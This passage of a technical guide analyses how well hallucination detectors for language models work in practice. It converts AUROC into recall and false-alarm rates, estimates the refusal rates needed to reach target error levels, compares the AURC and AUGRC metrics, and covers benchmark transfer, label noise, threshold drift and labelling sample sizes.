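The AUROC doesn't determine f or t. f depends on the operator's threshold, and curves with the same area can have different values of t at the same f, as with token entropy and semantic entropy. Getting a pair of rates from an AUROC therefore requires assuming a shape for the curve. *Lognormal Lorenz and normal receiver operating characteristic curves as mirror images* (Irwin and Hautus, 2015) describes perhaps the most common choice, the equal-variance normal model. It assumes that the scores of correct answers follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that the scores of wrong answers follow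 the same curve shifted up by a distance d. This distance is 0 for a useless detector and grows as the detector improves.

Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For example, Φ(1.28) is about 0.90, so Φ⁻¹(0.90) is about 1.28. The detector flags answers that score above a threshold c. The share of correct answers it flags is f = 1 − Φ(c), so c = Φ⁻¹(1 − f). The wrong answers' scores are centred at d, so the share of wrong answers it flags is t = Φ(d − c).

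The AUROC supplies d. Take one wrong and one correct answer at random and subtract the correct answer's score from the wrong one's. The difference follows a bell curve with mean d and standard deviation √2, so it is positive with probability Φ(d/√2). That probability is the AUROC, which means that d = √2 · Φ⁻¹(AUROC). Putting the pieces together gives

t = Φ(√2 · Φ⁻¹(AUROC) − Φ⁻¹(1 − f))

At an AUROC of 0.90, d is 1.41 × 1.28 = 1.81. If the operator tolerates false alarms on 10% of correct answers, the threshold is 1.28 and the share of errors caught is t = Φ(0.53), or about 70%. At 1%, the threshold rises to 2.33 and the same detector catches Φ(−0.51), or about 30% of errors.

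A low base rate makes this worse. Suppose that 1% of answers are wrong and the operator wants at least half of the flags to be right. By the second odds formula, t must be at least 99 times f. Under the normal model, a detector with an AUROC of 0.90 reaches that ratio only at a false positive rate of about 0.1%, where it catches one error in ten.

### How well the normal model fits

Real scores don't have to follow bell curves, so the formula needs checking. Obeso and colleagues report the AUROC and the recall at a 10% false positive rate for each combination of five detectors, four datasets and two Llama models, giving 40 pairs. These seven pairs show the range.

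| Detector and dataset | AUROC | Recall predicted by the normal model | Measured recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA probe, TriviaQA (70B) | 0.983 | 96% | 95% |
| LoRA probe, LongFact (70B) | 0.905 | 72% | 72% |
| Linear probe, LongFact (70B) | 0.867 | 61% | 65% |
| Linear probe, MATH (70B) | 0.864 | 61% | 69% |
| Semantic entropy, LongFact (70B) | 0.714 | 31% | 39% |
| Token entropy, LongFact (70B) | 0.712 | 31% | 30% |
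| Perplexity, MATH (8B) | 0.714 | 32% | 16% |

In 33 of the 40 pairs, the prediction is within 5 percentage points of the measured recall. For the probes on long texts, which are probably the most relevant detectors for flagging errors in real time, it is never off by much more than 3 points. The largest error is in the last row, where the formula predicts twice the recall that perplexity achieved.

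The model seems good enough for a rough estimate, but not for choosing between two detectors with similar AUROCs. On MATH with the 70B language model, the LoRA probe has a higher AUROC than the linear probe (0.875 against 0.864), but at a false positive rate of 10% it catches 65% of the wrong solutions, while the linear probe catches 69%.

All 40 pairs also have the same false positive rate. They provide little evidence of how well the formula works at 1%, where the result depends on the few correct answers with the highest scores, or at 80%, where a weak detector may have to operate.

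### Cutting errors from 20% to 5%

Suppose a system gets 20% of its answers wrong, and the operator wants to know how many questions it must refuse so that no more than 5% of the answers it gives are wrong. Franc and colleagues call this the bounded-improvement model, in which the system answers as many questions as possible while keeping the selective risk (here, the error rate among the answers it gives) below a target. They prove that the best strategy is to refuse the cases with the highest probability of error, so the operator only has to find the cut-off.

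The operator wants to reduce the odds of error from 0.2 / 0.8 = 1/4 to 0.05 / 0.95 = 1/19. The multiplier (1 − t) / (1 − f) must therefore be 4/19, or about 0.21. The threshold in the first table had a multiplier of 0.31, which is too high, so the operator has to lower the threshold and accept more false alarms.

For an AUROC of 0.90, the normal model gives a multiplier of 0.21 at t = 0.83 and f = 0.20. Out of 1,000 answers, 200 are wrong, and the detector flags 166 of them. It also flags 157 of the 800 correct answers. The system refuses the 323 flagged questions and answers the other 677, getting 34 of them (5%) wrong.

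Even a detector that ranked every wrong answer above every correct one would have to refuse 158 of the 200 wrong answers to meet the target, leaving 42 errors among 842 answers. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) uses this ideal ranking as an upper bound and measures how far real systems fall short of it. The next table gives the refusal rates for several AUROCs and includes a looser 10% error target for comparison.

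| AUROC | Refusals to reach 10% error | Refusals to reach 5% error | Correct answers lost at 5% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 (perfect ranking) | 11% | 16% | 0% |
| 0.98 | 11% | 17% | 2% |
| 0.90 | 16% | 32% | 20% |
| 0.87 | 19% | 40% | 29% |
| 0.80 | 30% | 62% | 55% |
| 0.71 | 54% | 90% | 88% |

The AUROCs of 0.98, 0.90 and 0.71 are roughly those of the LoRA probe on trivia, the LoRA probe on long texts and semantic entropy on long texts. These detectors differ more in practice than their AUROCs alone suggest. For this target, going from 0.98 to 0.90 nearly doubles the refusals, and almost all of the additional refused answers are correct. At 0.71, the system answers only about 100 questions in 1,000 and still gets five of them wrong, so most users would probably stop using it.

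Refusals climb so steeply because the two bell curves overlap. At an AUROC of 0.71, their centres are only 0.78 standard deviations apart, so the system accepts many wrong answers along with the correct ones unless it accepts only the very lowest scores. The milder target requires far fewer refusals at every AUROC below 0.98. At an AUROC of 0.90, halving the error rate from 20% to 10% means refusing 16% of questions, and halving it again means refusing another 16%.

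In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, Phalod (2026) gave multiple-choice questions to five small open models, then asked each model whether its own answer was correct and used the probability it assigned to "True" as a confidence score. On ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult science questions, Qwen2.5-7B answered 60.2% correctly and the score had an AUROC of 0.886. The table compares the measured coverage with the coverage that the normal model predicts from this accuracy and AUROC.

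| Error rate allowed among given answers | Predicted coverage | Measured coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 67.9% | 66.6% |
| 10% | 46.6% | 46.3% |

The agreement is close, but it doesn't hold everywhere. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, the same language model got 47.1% of its answers wrong and the score had an AUROC of 0.667. The normal model predicts that the system could answer about 6% of the questions while keeping errors at 20%, but it could actually answer only 0.9%. Either figure would make the score nearly useless for this purpose. Evidently, some of the language model's most confident answers were wrong, and when so few questions are answered, a handful of confident errors is enough to push the error rate above 20%.

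Ye and colleagues tested the effect of refusing a fixed share of cases in eight models that call software functions, for example to send money or change a database, where an error can be hard to undo. On requests that required several calls chosen from a list of functions, refusing the 30% with the highest uncertainty raised accuracy from 79% to 86%. A perfect ranking would have raised it to 100%, since only 21% of the calls were wrong. The uncertainty score had an average AUROC of 0.78, for which the normal model predicts an accuracy of about 89%, but the comparison is rough because it uses an average over eight different models.

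### Two detectors with the same AUROC

The equal-variance model assumes that the scores of wrong and correct answers are equally spread out. If they aren't, two detectors with the same AUROC can behave very differently. *Comparison of Semiparametric, Parametric, and Nonparametric ROC Analysis for Continuous Diagnostic Tests* gives the more general formula that medical researchers use:

t = Φ(a + b · Φ⁻¹(f)), with AUROC = Φ(a / √(1 + b²))

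Here b is the standard deviation of the correct answers' scores divided by that of the wrong answers' scores, and a is the distance between the two means, measured in standard deviations of the wrong answers' scores. When b = 1, this is the equal-variance model. For any other b, some value of a keeps the AUROC at 0.90.

Two invented detectors differ in b. Detector A has b = 0.6, so the scores of wrong answers are more spread out than those of correct ones. Detector B has b = 1/0.6 ≈ 1.67, so the scores of correct answers are more spread out. The base rate is again 20%.

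| | Detector A | Equal spread | Detector B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Recall at 1% false positives | 54% | 30% | 8% |
| Recall at 10% false positives | 77% | 70% | 64% |
| Refusals to reach 5% error | 31% | 32% | 31% |
| Refusals to reach 2% error | impossible | 56% | 42% |

If false alarms must be rare, Detector A is far better. At a false positive rate of 1%, it catches more than half of the errors, while Detector B catches one in twelve. Detector A would suit the law librarian from the earlier example, who has to check each flagged citation by hand.

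Detector B becomes the better choice if the operator needs a very low error rate. Detector A catches many wrong answers with few false alarms because it gives them very high scores, but it gives some other wrong answers lower scores than almost any correct answer. These include popular misconceptions that a model repeats confidently. Raising the refusal rate removes correct answers faster than it removes these errors. The error rate among given answers therefore falls no lower than about 2.8%, with 85% of questions refused, and refusing more raises it again. Detector B gives few errors such low scores, so it can reach a 2% error rate by refusing 42% of questions.

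All three detectors have almost the same refusal rate at the 5% target. So the refusal rates in the previous section's table don't depend much on the assumption of equal spread when the AUROC is 0.90, but recall at a 1% false positive rate depends on it heavily.

Ye and colleagues found a milder case of this in real data. A score that sums the uncertainty of all the tokens in a single answer had an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.74 for a version of semantic entropy adapted to function calls. But semantic entropy scored slightly higher, 0.43 against 0.40, on a measure of how much refusing up to 30% of the calls helps.

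### Averaging the undetected errors

Researchers who compare methods often don't know which threshold an operator will eventually pick. They would like a single number like the AUROC, but one that also reflects how often the underlying model is wrong. Traub and colleagues propose the area under the generalized risk coverage curve, or AUGRC. It averages the undetected-error rate, which they call generalized risk, over all levels of coverage, from a system that refuses everything to one that answers everything. Lower is better, and the worst possible value is 0.5.

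They show that the AUGRC depends only on the AUROC and the accuracy, acc, which is 1 − e:

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) · acc · (1 − acc) + ½(1 − acc)²

One way to see why is to pick two questions at random and set the threshold so that the system just accepts the second. The AUGRC is the probability that the system then accepts a wrong answer to the first. The first answer is wrong with probability 1 − acc. If the second is also wrong, which has probability 1 − acc, the first has the lower error score half the time, and this gives the term ½(1 − acc)². If the second is correct, which has probability acc, the system accepts the first answer only when the detector ranks the pair incorrectly. That has probability 1 − AUROC, which gives the other term, acc(1 − acc)(1 − AUROC).

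The example used to introduce the ROC curve had two wrong answers, scored 0.9 and 0.4, and three correct ones, scored 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, which gave an AUROC of 5/6. For this example, the formula gives (1/6) × 0.6 × 0.4 + ½ × 0.4² = 0.04 + 0.08 = 0.12. As the system accepts the answers one at a time, from the lowest score to the highest, the undetected-error rate starts at 0 and then takes the values 0, 0, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4. The area under the line joining these points is also 0.12.

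Since accuracy appears in both terms, a more accurate model with a weaker detector can leave fewer undetected errors. Compare a model with an accuracy of 0.9 and a detector with an AUROC of 0.71 to a model with an accuracy of 0.7 and a detector with an AUROC of 0.90:

0.29 × 0.9 × 0.1 + ½ × 0.1² = 0.026 + 0.005 = 0.031

0.10 × 0.7 × 0.3 + ½ × 0.3² = 0.021 + 0.045 = 0.066

Averaged over all coverage levels, the more accurate model leaves undetected errors on 3.1% of questions and the less accurate one on 6.6%. Even a perfect detector would only reduce the less accurate model's rate to 4.5%, which is still higher than the more accurate model's. A developer using the less accurate model would do better to improve the model than the detector.

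An average may not show the case that matters to a particular operator. Under the normal model, each system must refuse these shares of questions to reach a given error rate among its answers.

| Error rate wanted | Accuracy 0.9, AUROC 0.71 | Accuracy 0.7, AUROC 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 34% |
| 5% | 47% | 51% |
| 2% | 92% | 72% |

The more accurate model does much better when the allowed error rate is 10%, where it needs no detector, and slightly better at 5%. It does worse at 2% because its weak detector can't separate the last few errors from the correct answers.

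In a very similar measurement, Phalod compared two ways of getting answers and confidence scores from Qwen2.5-7B on ARC-Challenge. One asks the model to check its own answers. The other takes less compute. It picks the option with the highest total probability and uses that probability as the confidence score. The probability method's AUROC was only 0.753, against 0.886 for the self-check, but it picks different answers, and more of them are right. When each system refused a fifth of the questions, 23.5% of the answers given by the probability method were wrong, against 27.1% with the self-check. As a share of all questions, that is 18.8% undetected errors against 21.7%. With a strict limit of 10% errors among given answers, the self-check did better, answering 46.3% of the questions against 33.4%.

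### The dispute over AURC

The most common single metric for systems that can refuse is the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), rather than the AUROC. The AURC averages the selective risk, which is the number of undetected errors divided by the number of questions answered, over all levels of coverage. The area under the generalized risk-coverage curve (AUGRC) instead divides the undetected errors by the total number of questions.

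The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) gives heavy weight to a few confident errors. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues, 2025) derives the exact weight. A wrong answer with higher confidence than a share G of all answers is given at every coverage above 1 − G. At coverage c, the error rate is calculated over only a share c of the questions, so the wrong answer's contribution is proportional to 1/c. Integrating 1/c from 1 − G to 1 gives a weight of −ln(1 − G). The AUGRC does not divide by c, so the weight is G.

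| Confidence rank of the wrong answer | Weight in AUGRC | Weight in AURC |
|---|---|---|
| Middle (G = 0.5) | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Top 10% (G = 0.9) | 0.90 | 2.30 |
| Top 1% (G = 0.99) | 0.99 | 4.61 |
| Top 0.1% (G = 0.999) | 1.00 | 6.91 |

Traub and colleagues object that this can make a worse system look better. Three hypothetical detectors each rank 20 answers, four of them wrong, with the answer rated safest in position 1.

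| Positions of the wrong answers | AUROC | AUGRC | AURC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 18, 19 and 20 | 0.75 | 0.060 | 0.195 |
| 13, 14, 15 and 16 | 0.75 | 0.060 | 0.077 |
| 11, 12, 13 and 14 | 0.625 | 0.080 | 0.108 |

The detectors in the top two rows have the same accuracy and AUROC, but a single confident error makes the top one's AURC two and a half times as high as the other's. The detector in the bottom row ranks the answers less well than the top one but has a lower, and therefore better, AURC.

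Traub and colleagues found the same reversal on CIFAR-10, a standard image-labelling test. Of the two methods they compared, the one with lower accuracy and lower AUROC had the better AURC. The other method made 446 errors, and four of them caused the first four peaks in its selective risk, at coverages up to about 27%. The researchers found that the images behind such confident errors were ambiguous or mislabelled. That method's AURC may therefore have been worse partly because of mistakes in the test set, and hallucination labels contain mistakes too. On five of six image datasets, switching from AURC to AUGRC changed which of 13 methods ranked in the top three.

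AURC still has a useful interpretation. Franc and colleagues point out that it is the selective risk to expect if the target coverage is picked at random. Confident errors also matter a great deal when a system answers only the questions it is surest about. In the top row of the table, a user who received only the answer ranked safest would get a wrong one. An operator in medicine or law who expects to refuse most questions might reasonably want a measure that heavily penalizes such errors. But AUGRC seems the better default for comparing detectors in general, because it always improves when either accuracy or AUROC does, and low coverages that few products would use don't dominate it.

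Neither average can replace the rates at the threshold a specific product uses. If an operator can rule out some levels of coverage, Traub and colleagues suggest computing the AUGRC over only the remaining range.

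## Do benchmark scores and error rates carry over to real use?

Calculating refusal and error rates from a benchmark score assumes that the model makes errors as often on users' questions as on the test questions, and that the detector separates wrong answers from correct ones equally well on both. Often neither assumption holds. Researchers need plenty of errors to test a detector, so they tend to pick questions that models get wrong, and some also leave out the cases that are hardest to judge.

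### Published base rates

Some of the highest base rates of error come from SimpleQA. When Obeso and colleagues had five open models answer its questions from memory, between 72% and 95% of the attempted answers were wrong.

*A Benchmark for Hallucination Detection in VLMs for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* (Lawal, Oli and colleagues, 2026) put 4,392 questions about images of the digestive tract to five open models that can read images. Between 44% and 77% of the answers were counted as wrong, under a strict standard that rejected any answer with even one clinical inaccuracy. In one example, a model repeatedly answered "Colon" for an image of the cecum, which is arguably imprecise rather than false, since the cecum is the first part of the large intestine.

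In law, Charlotin's database of court decisions gives a count but not an error rate, because nobody knows how many correct filings lawyers have written with AI.

The error rate per answer also depends on the length of the answers. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) uses RAGTruth, a dataset in which models answer from supplied documents and people mark any passage that the documents don't support. For Llama-2-13B, 27% of the shortest fifth of answers contained such a passage, compared with 85% of the longest fifth. Even if every claim had the same independent 2% chance of being wrong, 10% of answers with five claims would contain an error, compared with 45% of answers with 30 claims. A rate per claim therefore can't be compared with a rate per answer unless the number of claims per answer is known.

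The wording of the prompt matters too. Obeso and colleagues added a sentence to their LongFact questions asking for as many specific details as possible, such as names, numbers and dates. A user who asks the same question without that sentence will probably get fewer details, including fewer invented ones.

None of these figures is a good estimate for a leading model in late 2026. They come from open models with at most 70 billion parameters, some of them several years old, and the SimpleQA models couldn't look anything up. A leading model with web search presumably makes far fewer errors on ordinary questions. A team that hasn't measured its own base rate should do its calculations for a wide range of rates.

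### A test with the borderline questions removed

Obeso and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.98 for TriviaQA on a filtered set of questions. They sampled five answers to each question and kept the question only if all five were right or all five were wrong. They then balanced the set so that half of the answers were wrong.

Balancing the set leaves the AUROC unchanged, but the filter probably raises it. A question that the model answers correctly with probability p stays in the set with probability p⁵ + (1 − p)⁵, which is 95% for p = 0.99, 59% for p = 0.9 and 6% for p = 0.5. The test therefore leaves out most of the questions that the model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong.

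Suppose 60% of the wrong answers and 60% of the correct ones come from clear-cut questions, and the rest come from borderline ones. The detector ranks a pair correctly 98% of the time if both answers are from clear-cut questions, 85% if only one is, and 55% if neither is (all invented numbers). The filtered test would give an AUROC of 0.98, but the AUROC for all questions would be

0.6² × 0.98 + 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.85 + 0.4² × 0.55 ≈ 0.85

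The SimpleQA experiment had no such filter, so it gives some idea of how large the drop can be. Obeso and colleagues withheld every answer in which any token scored above 0.5. Before this, Llama-3.3-70B gave 212 correct and 549 wrong answers per 1,000 questions. Afterwards, 96 correct and 95 wrong answers remained, so the detector had flagged 83% of the wrong answers and 55% of the correct ones. Under the equal-variance normal model, those two rates imply an AUROC of about 0.72.

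| Model | Wrong answers flagged | Correct answers flagged | Implied AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 83% | 55% | 0.72 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86% | 46% | 0.80 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 80% | 48% | 0.74 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 87% | 61% | 0.73 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 87% | 71% | 0.65 |

The implied AUROCs are rough, and the filter can't be the only reason for the gap. The two Llama probes were trained on other TriviaQA questions but not on SimpleQA. The SimpleQA test also used the highest score anywhere in the response, while the TriviaQA test scored only the words that gave the answer. Still, an operator who expected an AUROC of 0.98 on short factual questions would have got a much lower one on SimpleQA.

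### Errors in the labels

A detector's measured rates also depend on how accurate the labels are. A person independently checked 50 of the entities that Claude labelled for Obeso and colleagues, and agreed with Claude on 84% of them. With so few cases, the true agreement rate could plausibly be from about 71% to 92%.

For a larger check, the researchers had a model rewrite Wikipedia passages and plant 904 errors in them. The labelling process caught 729 of these, or 80.6%. It missed the other 175 because it never picked out the altered text, so a test that scores only labelled entities leaves them out. The process also labelled 15.8% of the unaltered entities as errors.

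That false positive rate can greatly distort a base rate. If 5% of the entities in a text were wrong, the labels would mark 20% as wrong (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.158). A perfect detector would flag only the 5% that were wrong, so its recall measured against these labels would be 25%. The labels' real accuracy may be better or worse than this, since planted errors in Wikipedia text differ from a model's own mistakes.

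Label errors can also make a detector look better than it is. Obeso and colleagues used Claude to label both the training and test data for their probes, following the same process. If Claude tends to reject true but obscure facts, a probe can learn to flag obscure facts, and the test will count those flags as correct. Relabelling 224 answers with a stronger Claude model raised the AUROC by about 0.01, so the results don't depend on one labeller. But two models from the same developer, following the same procedure, may well make the same mistakes.

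Labels based on word matching can be very inaccurate. In *Does the Ranking Hold?*, Mittal and Mittal (2026) tested four detectors on two small models, using an automatic labeller that compares the wording of each answer with reference answers. On TruthfulQA, the AUROCs were between 0.46 and 0.59. The labeller put the models' accuracy at about 60%, whereas published figures for models of this size are below 30%, so it must have accepted many wrong answers. Mittal and Mittal attribute the poor results to the labeller rather than the detectors. This is only partly convincing, because similar detectors also do poorly on TruthfulQA in studies that use other labels.

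### Scores that wording alone can explain

A detector can also score well by picking up on something that exists only in the test. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) compared 22 detection methods on six test sets. In four of them, the input already contains a correct answer and a wrong one, so the model doesn't write its own. The paper includes a baseline that has no access to the model and only measures how similar the words of the wrong answer and the reference answer are. It reached an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval, a popular set of this kind, and 0.89 on a set of legal questions.

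This baseline shows that the wrong and correct answers differ in wording, but not that any particular probe relies on the difference. A second, more persuasive experiment tested the researchers' own probe, which compares hidden states from four layers. The probe's AUROC was 0.96 on HaluEval but fell to 0.62 on answers that the model wrote freely.

Wording may explain part of the high scores on HaluBench, which Hussain and Kantarcioglu class as freely written, but probably not all of them. Their probe reached 0.915 and an older probe, SAPLMA, reached 0.911, while the wording baseline scored 0.77.

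Hussain and Kantarcioglu's conclusion about RAGTruth is weaker. They describe every method as close to chance on it, with AUROCs between 0.43 and 0.57, although their results include one of 0.78. SAPLMA scored 0.46 with Llama-3.3-70B, but between 0.70 and 0.78 with the four smaller models in *OpenHalDet*, and Rathmayr and colleagues' probe reached almost 0.9 on the same benchmark. The studies differ in their models and labels. Hussain and Kantarcioglu also had only about 400 training examples from RAGTruth, for a probe with 49,164 inputs. Their low scores seem more likely to result from too little training data than from a lack of information in the hidden states.

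The clue in HaluEval is absent when real users ask questions. The long-form results of Obeso and colleagues don't have this problem, because their models wrote the answers themselves with no reference answer in the prompt. Their probes may still respond partly to wording, but that does no harm if the same wording accompanies errors in the product.

### Results change with the task

Agnimo and colleagues compared 46 uncertainty estimators on four tasks: answering from documents, giving short factual answers, writing long factual answers, and declining questions about things that don't exist. They used three open models from 2023 or soon after, and found that the link between uncertainty and hallucination was often weak. Most estimators worked moderately well or better on short factual answers, but many were close to useless on RAGTruth.

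An estimator's rank on one task also barely predicted its rank on another. Kendall's τ measures how well two rankings agree, from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. When the task changed and the model stayed the same, the average τ was between 0.09 and 0.13, which means that two estimators kept the same order only about 55% of the time. When the model changed and the task stayed the same, τ was between 0.30 and 0.71. A team choosing a detector should therefore give more weight to results on a similar task than to results on a similar model.

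For Llama-2-13B on RAGTruth, none of the estimators beat counting the tokens in the answer, which had an AUROC of 0.75. Token count ranked answers well because longer answers contained more errors, but among answers of similar length its average AUROC was only 0.54 to 0.57. It would be almost useless in a product whose answers are all about the same length. Comparing a detector with answer length is an easy way to catch this problem.

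That study didn't test probes trained on labelled errors, but their performance also varies by task. In *OpenHalDet*, the AUROC of one such probe, SAPLMA, for Llama-3.1-8B was 0.93 on calls to software tools and 0.67 on summaries. For the smaller Llama-3.2-3B, it was 0.57 on summaries.

Training a probe on one dataset and using it on another is riskier still. Hussain and Kantarcioglu tried all 30 such combinations of their six test sets. Only two gave an AUROC above 0.60, and the best was 0.725. Some were much worse than chance; a probe trained on their medical set scored 0.33 on HaluBench. Their training sets were small, and the probes of Obeso and colleagues, which had far more examples, carried over well to medical questions. Broad training data evidently helps, but a team can't assume a probe will carry over without testing it.

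### What changes when the model improves

A better model makes fewer errors, so flag precision falls even if the detector works as well as before. The remaining errors may also be harder to detect. Training a model to decline when it is unsure, or letting it search, removes many of the errors that came with visible uncertainty, so confident mistakes make up a larger share of those that remain.

Training a model to reason before answering can make its answers more accurate but its confidence scores worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) provides the best evidence for this. It uses generated tasks with exactly one right answer, such as multiplying matrices or predicting the output of a program, so its labels contain no errors. It compares pairs of models with the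 same architecture and size, only one of which was trained to reason. Relative to the other model, the reasoning model got 78% more of the output elements right, but the AUROC of its confidence scores was 23% lower. A drop of that size would take an AUROC from 0.80 to about 0.61. One plausible reason is that a reasoning model has already reached its conclusion when it writes the final answer, so it gives the answer's tokens a high probability even if the reasoning was wrong.

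Those scores came from token probabilities and the models' stated confidence, so the result may not apply to probes. Other studies found no general decline. *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal LLMs* (Seifi, Dorovatas and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve open models on questions about images. Newer and larger models were more accurate, but each model's average AUROC was between 0.67 and 0.75. In the study by Obeso and colleagues, the LoRA probe did slightly better on the 70B Llama model than on the 8B one. Errors don't always become harder to detect as models improve, but a team should check whether they have after an upgrade.

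The next table shows how each change affects 1,000 answers. The false positive rate is 10% throughout, and the recall comes from the normal model.

| | Old model | Better model, same AUROC | Better model, lower AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate of errors | 20% | 5% | 5% |
| AUROC | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Errors flagged | 140 | 35 | 23 |
| Errors missed | 60 | 15 | 27 |
| Correct answers flagged | 80 | 95 | 95 |
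| Flag precision | 64% | 27% | 20% |

Users are better off with the new model, with or without the detector. Even without it, the new model's 5% error rate is lower than the 7.7% that remains when the old model withholds its flagged answers. But the detector is much less useful on the new model, where it flags about four correct answers for every error it catches (last column). Raising the threshold until it flags only 1% of correct answers would cut the false alarms to about 10, but it would then catch only about 6 of the 50 errors.

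### Moving a threshold to new data

A detector can rank answers as well as before and still produce a very different refusal rate if all its scores shift. Suppose the operator sets the threshold so that a detector with an AUROC of 0.90 flags 10% of correct answers. Users then start asking about a less familiar subject, and every score rises by half a standard deviation. The AUROC is still 0.90, but the detector now flags 22% of correct answers and 85% of wrong ones.

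With a base error rate of 20%, the shift in scores raises the share of flagged answers from 22% to 34%. The same rise would occur if the scores had not moved but the base error rate had doubled to 40%. The operator should raise the threshold if the scores have shifted, but if the base error rate has doubled, the model is failing twice as often. Someone has to check a sample of the answers to find out which has happened, because the share of flagged answers is the same in both cases.

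Seifi and colleagues measured how well a single threshold works across several kinds of question. For each model and method, they chose the threshold that worked best on a mixture of examples from all the benchmarks and applied it unchanged to each one. They counted a decision as right if the detector flagged a wrong answer or left a correct one unflagged. A detector that never flags anything is therefore right whenever the model's answer is correct. Kernel language entropy, which appears in the table, is related to semantic entropy.

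| Share of right decisions | Short answers | One-sentence answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never flagging | 62.0% | 68.7% | 55.6% |
| Highest token entropy | 70.0% | 62.3% | 58.7% |
| Kernel language entropy | 73.4% | 63.7% | 68.8% |

On one-sentence answers, both detectors did worse than never flagging. Their AUROCs of 0.64 and 0.68 show that they carried some information, but the shared threshold was wrong for these answers. That threshold had been chosen partly on examples from the same benchmark, so the results could be worse on an entirely new kind of question.

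A threshold doesn't carry over reliably between models either. In the SimpleQA experiment, the same threshold of 0.5 flagged between 46% and 71% of correct answers, depending on the model. A linear probe also depends on the hidden states it was trained on, so retraining the model can make the probe's weights meaningless.

Even a change in sampling temperature, which controls how evenly the model spreads probability over possible tokens, can affect how well an error signal works. Seifi and colleagues found that the highest token entropy had an AUROC of 0.62 on short answers at a temperature of 0.1, and 0.75 at a temperature of 1. A team should therefore repeat its measurements after changing the model, its sampling settings, its instructions or the documents it searches, and when users begin asking different kinds of questions.

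### How many labelled cases a team needs

No published benchmark can replace a sample of the product's own answers, labelled by people who know the subject. A team can use this sample to estimate the base rate of errors and the true and false positive rates at its chosen threshold. It needs separate estimates for each kind of question it intends to treat differently. If the system already withholds flagged answers, it has to store them so that people can check which were correct.

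To measure a false positive rate, the team needs outputs it knows are correct. The table shows how precise the estimate is when exactly 1% of those outputs are flagged.

| Correct outputs checked | Outputs flagged | 95% confidence interval for the false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.0% to 5.4% |
| 500 | 5 | 0.3% to 2.3% |
| 1,500 | 15 | 0.6% to 1.6% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.8% to 1.2% |

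The team needs about 1,500 correct outputs to estimate a false-alarm rate of 1% to within roughly half a percentage point. If 20% of answers are wrong, it would have to label about 1,900 random answers to find that many correct ones. If it only needs to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, 299 correct outputs are enough if the detector flags none of them, 473 if it flags one, and 1,049 if it flags five.

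Recall is measured only on wrong outputs, so it is harder to estimate when the model makes few errors. Estimating a recall of 70% to within 10 percentage points takes about 80 errors. If 20% of answers are wrong, a random sample of 400 would contain about that many, but at 2% the team would need 4,000. Mittal and Mittal had too few correct answers instead. Their models got only 12 and 5 of 200 trivia questions right, according to their labels, so one detector's AUROC could have been anywhere from 0.50 to 0.86.

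A team can save work by sampling flagged and unflagged answers separately. Suppose the detector flags 400 of 10,000 answers. The team labels 200 of the flagged answers and finds that 150 are wrong and 50 are correct, which suggests 300 and 100 among all 400. It also labels 1,000 of the 9,600 unflagged answers and finds 20 errors, which suggests 192 in total. The estimates are then:

Base rate = (300 + 192) / 10,000 ≈ 4.9%

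True positive rate = 300 / 492 ≈ 61%

False positive rate = 100 / 9,508 ≈ 1.1%

These 1,200 labels put the false positive rate between about 0.8% and 1.3%. The true positive rate is much less certain, at roughly 50% to 72%, because it depends on only 20 errors found among the unflagged answers. Any further labelling should therefore focus on unflagged answers.

When a detector scores entities and many of them come from the same answers, 1,500 entities count as fewer than 1,500 independent cases. A common correction divides the number of entities by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of entities per answer and ρ is the correlation between flags within an answer. With 40 entities per answer and a correlation of 0.1, 1,500 entities count as about 300 independent ones. Labeling a few entities from each of many answers is therefore better.

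Labelling mistakes matter most when the false positive rate is low. If 2% of the outputs labelled correct are wrong, and the detector flags 70% of those, these mislabelled outputs add 1.4 percentage points to the measured false positive rate. A detector with a true rate of 1% would appear to have a rate of about 2.4%. The team can fix most of this with little work by having a second person check every apparent false alarm, since there will only be a few dozen.

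## How do flags on single tokens become a decision about a whole answer?

A detector that scores every token produces 300 scores for a 300-token answer, but an abstaining system has to make one decision about whether to show the answer. The rule that combines the scores determines how much one invented name counts against a page of correct text and how often the system withholds a long answer that is entirely correct.

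### Maximum, mean and trained combiners

The simplest rule gives the whole answer the score of its highest-scoring token. Obeso and colleagues apply this rule to the tokens within an entity and to whole MATH solutions, which have no entities. *RAGognizer* (2026), a paper on a detector for answers based on retrieved documents, uses the same rule and reports a higher average AUROC than any competing method on four question-answering benchmarks.

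There is good reason to score an entity by its highest token score. *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones* (2025) argues that the first token of a false passage carries a stronger signal than later ones. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) cites an AUROC of about 0.8 for the first token and about 0.5 for the rest. Averaging over an invented name would therefore mix one informative score with several uninformative ones.

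Averaging over a whole answer has the same weakness if only a few entities are wrong. Suppose entity scores are independent and follow the equal-variance normal model with an AUROC of 0.90. The table gives the AUROC for distinguishing an answer with errors from an entirely correct answer of the same length.

| Answer with errors | Highest score | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 entity, which is wrong | 0.90 | 0.90 |
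| 5 entities, 1 wrong | 0.79 | 0.72 |
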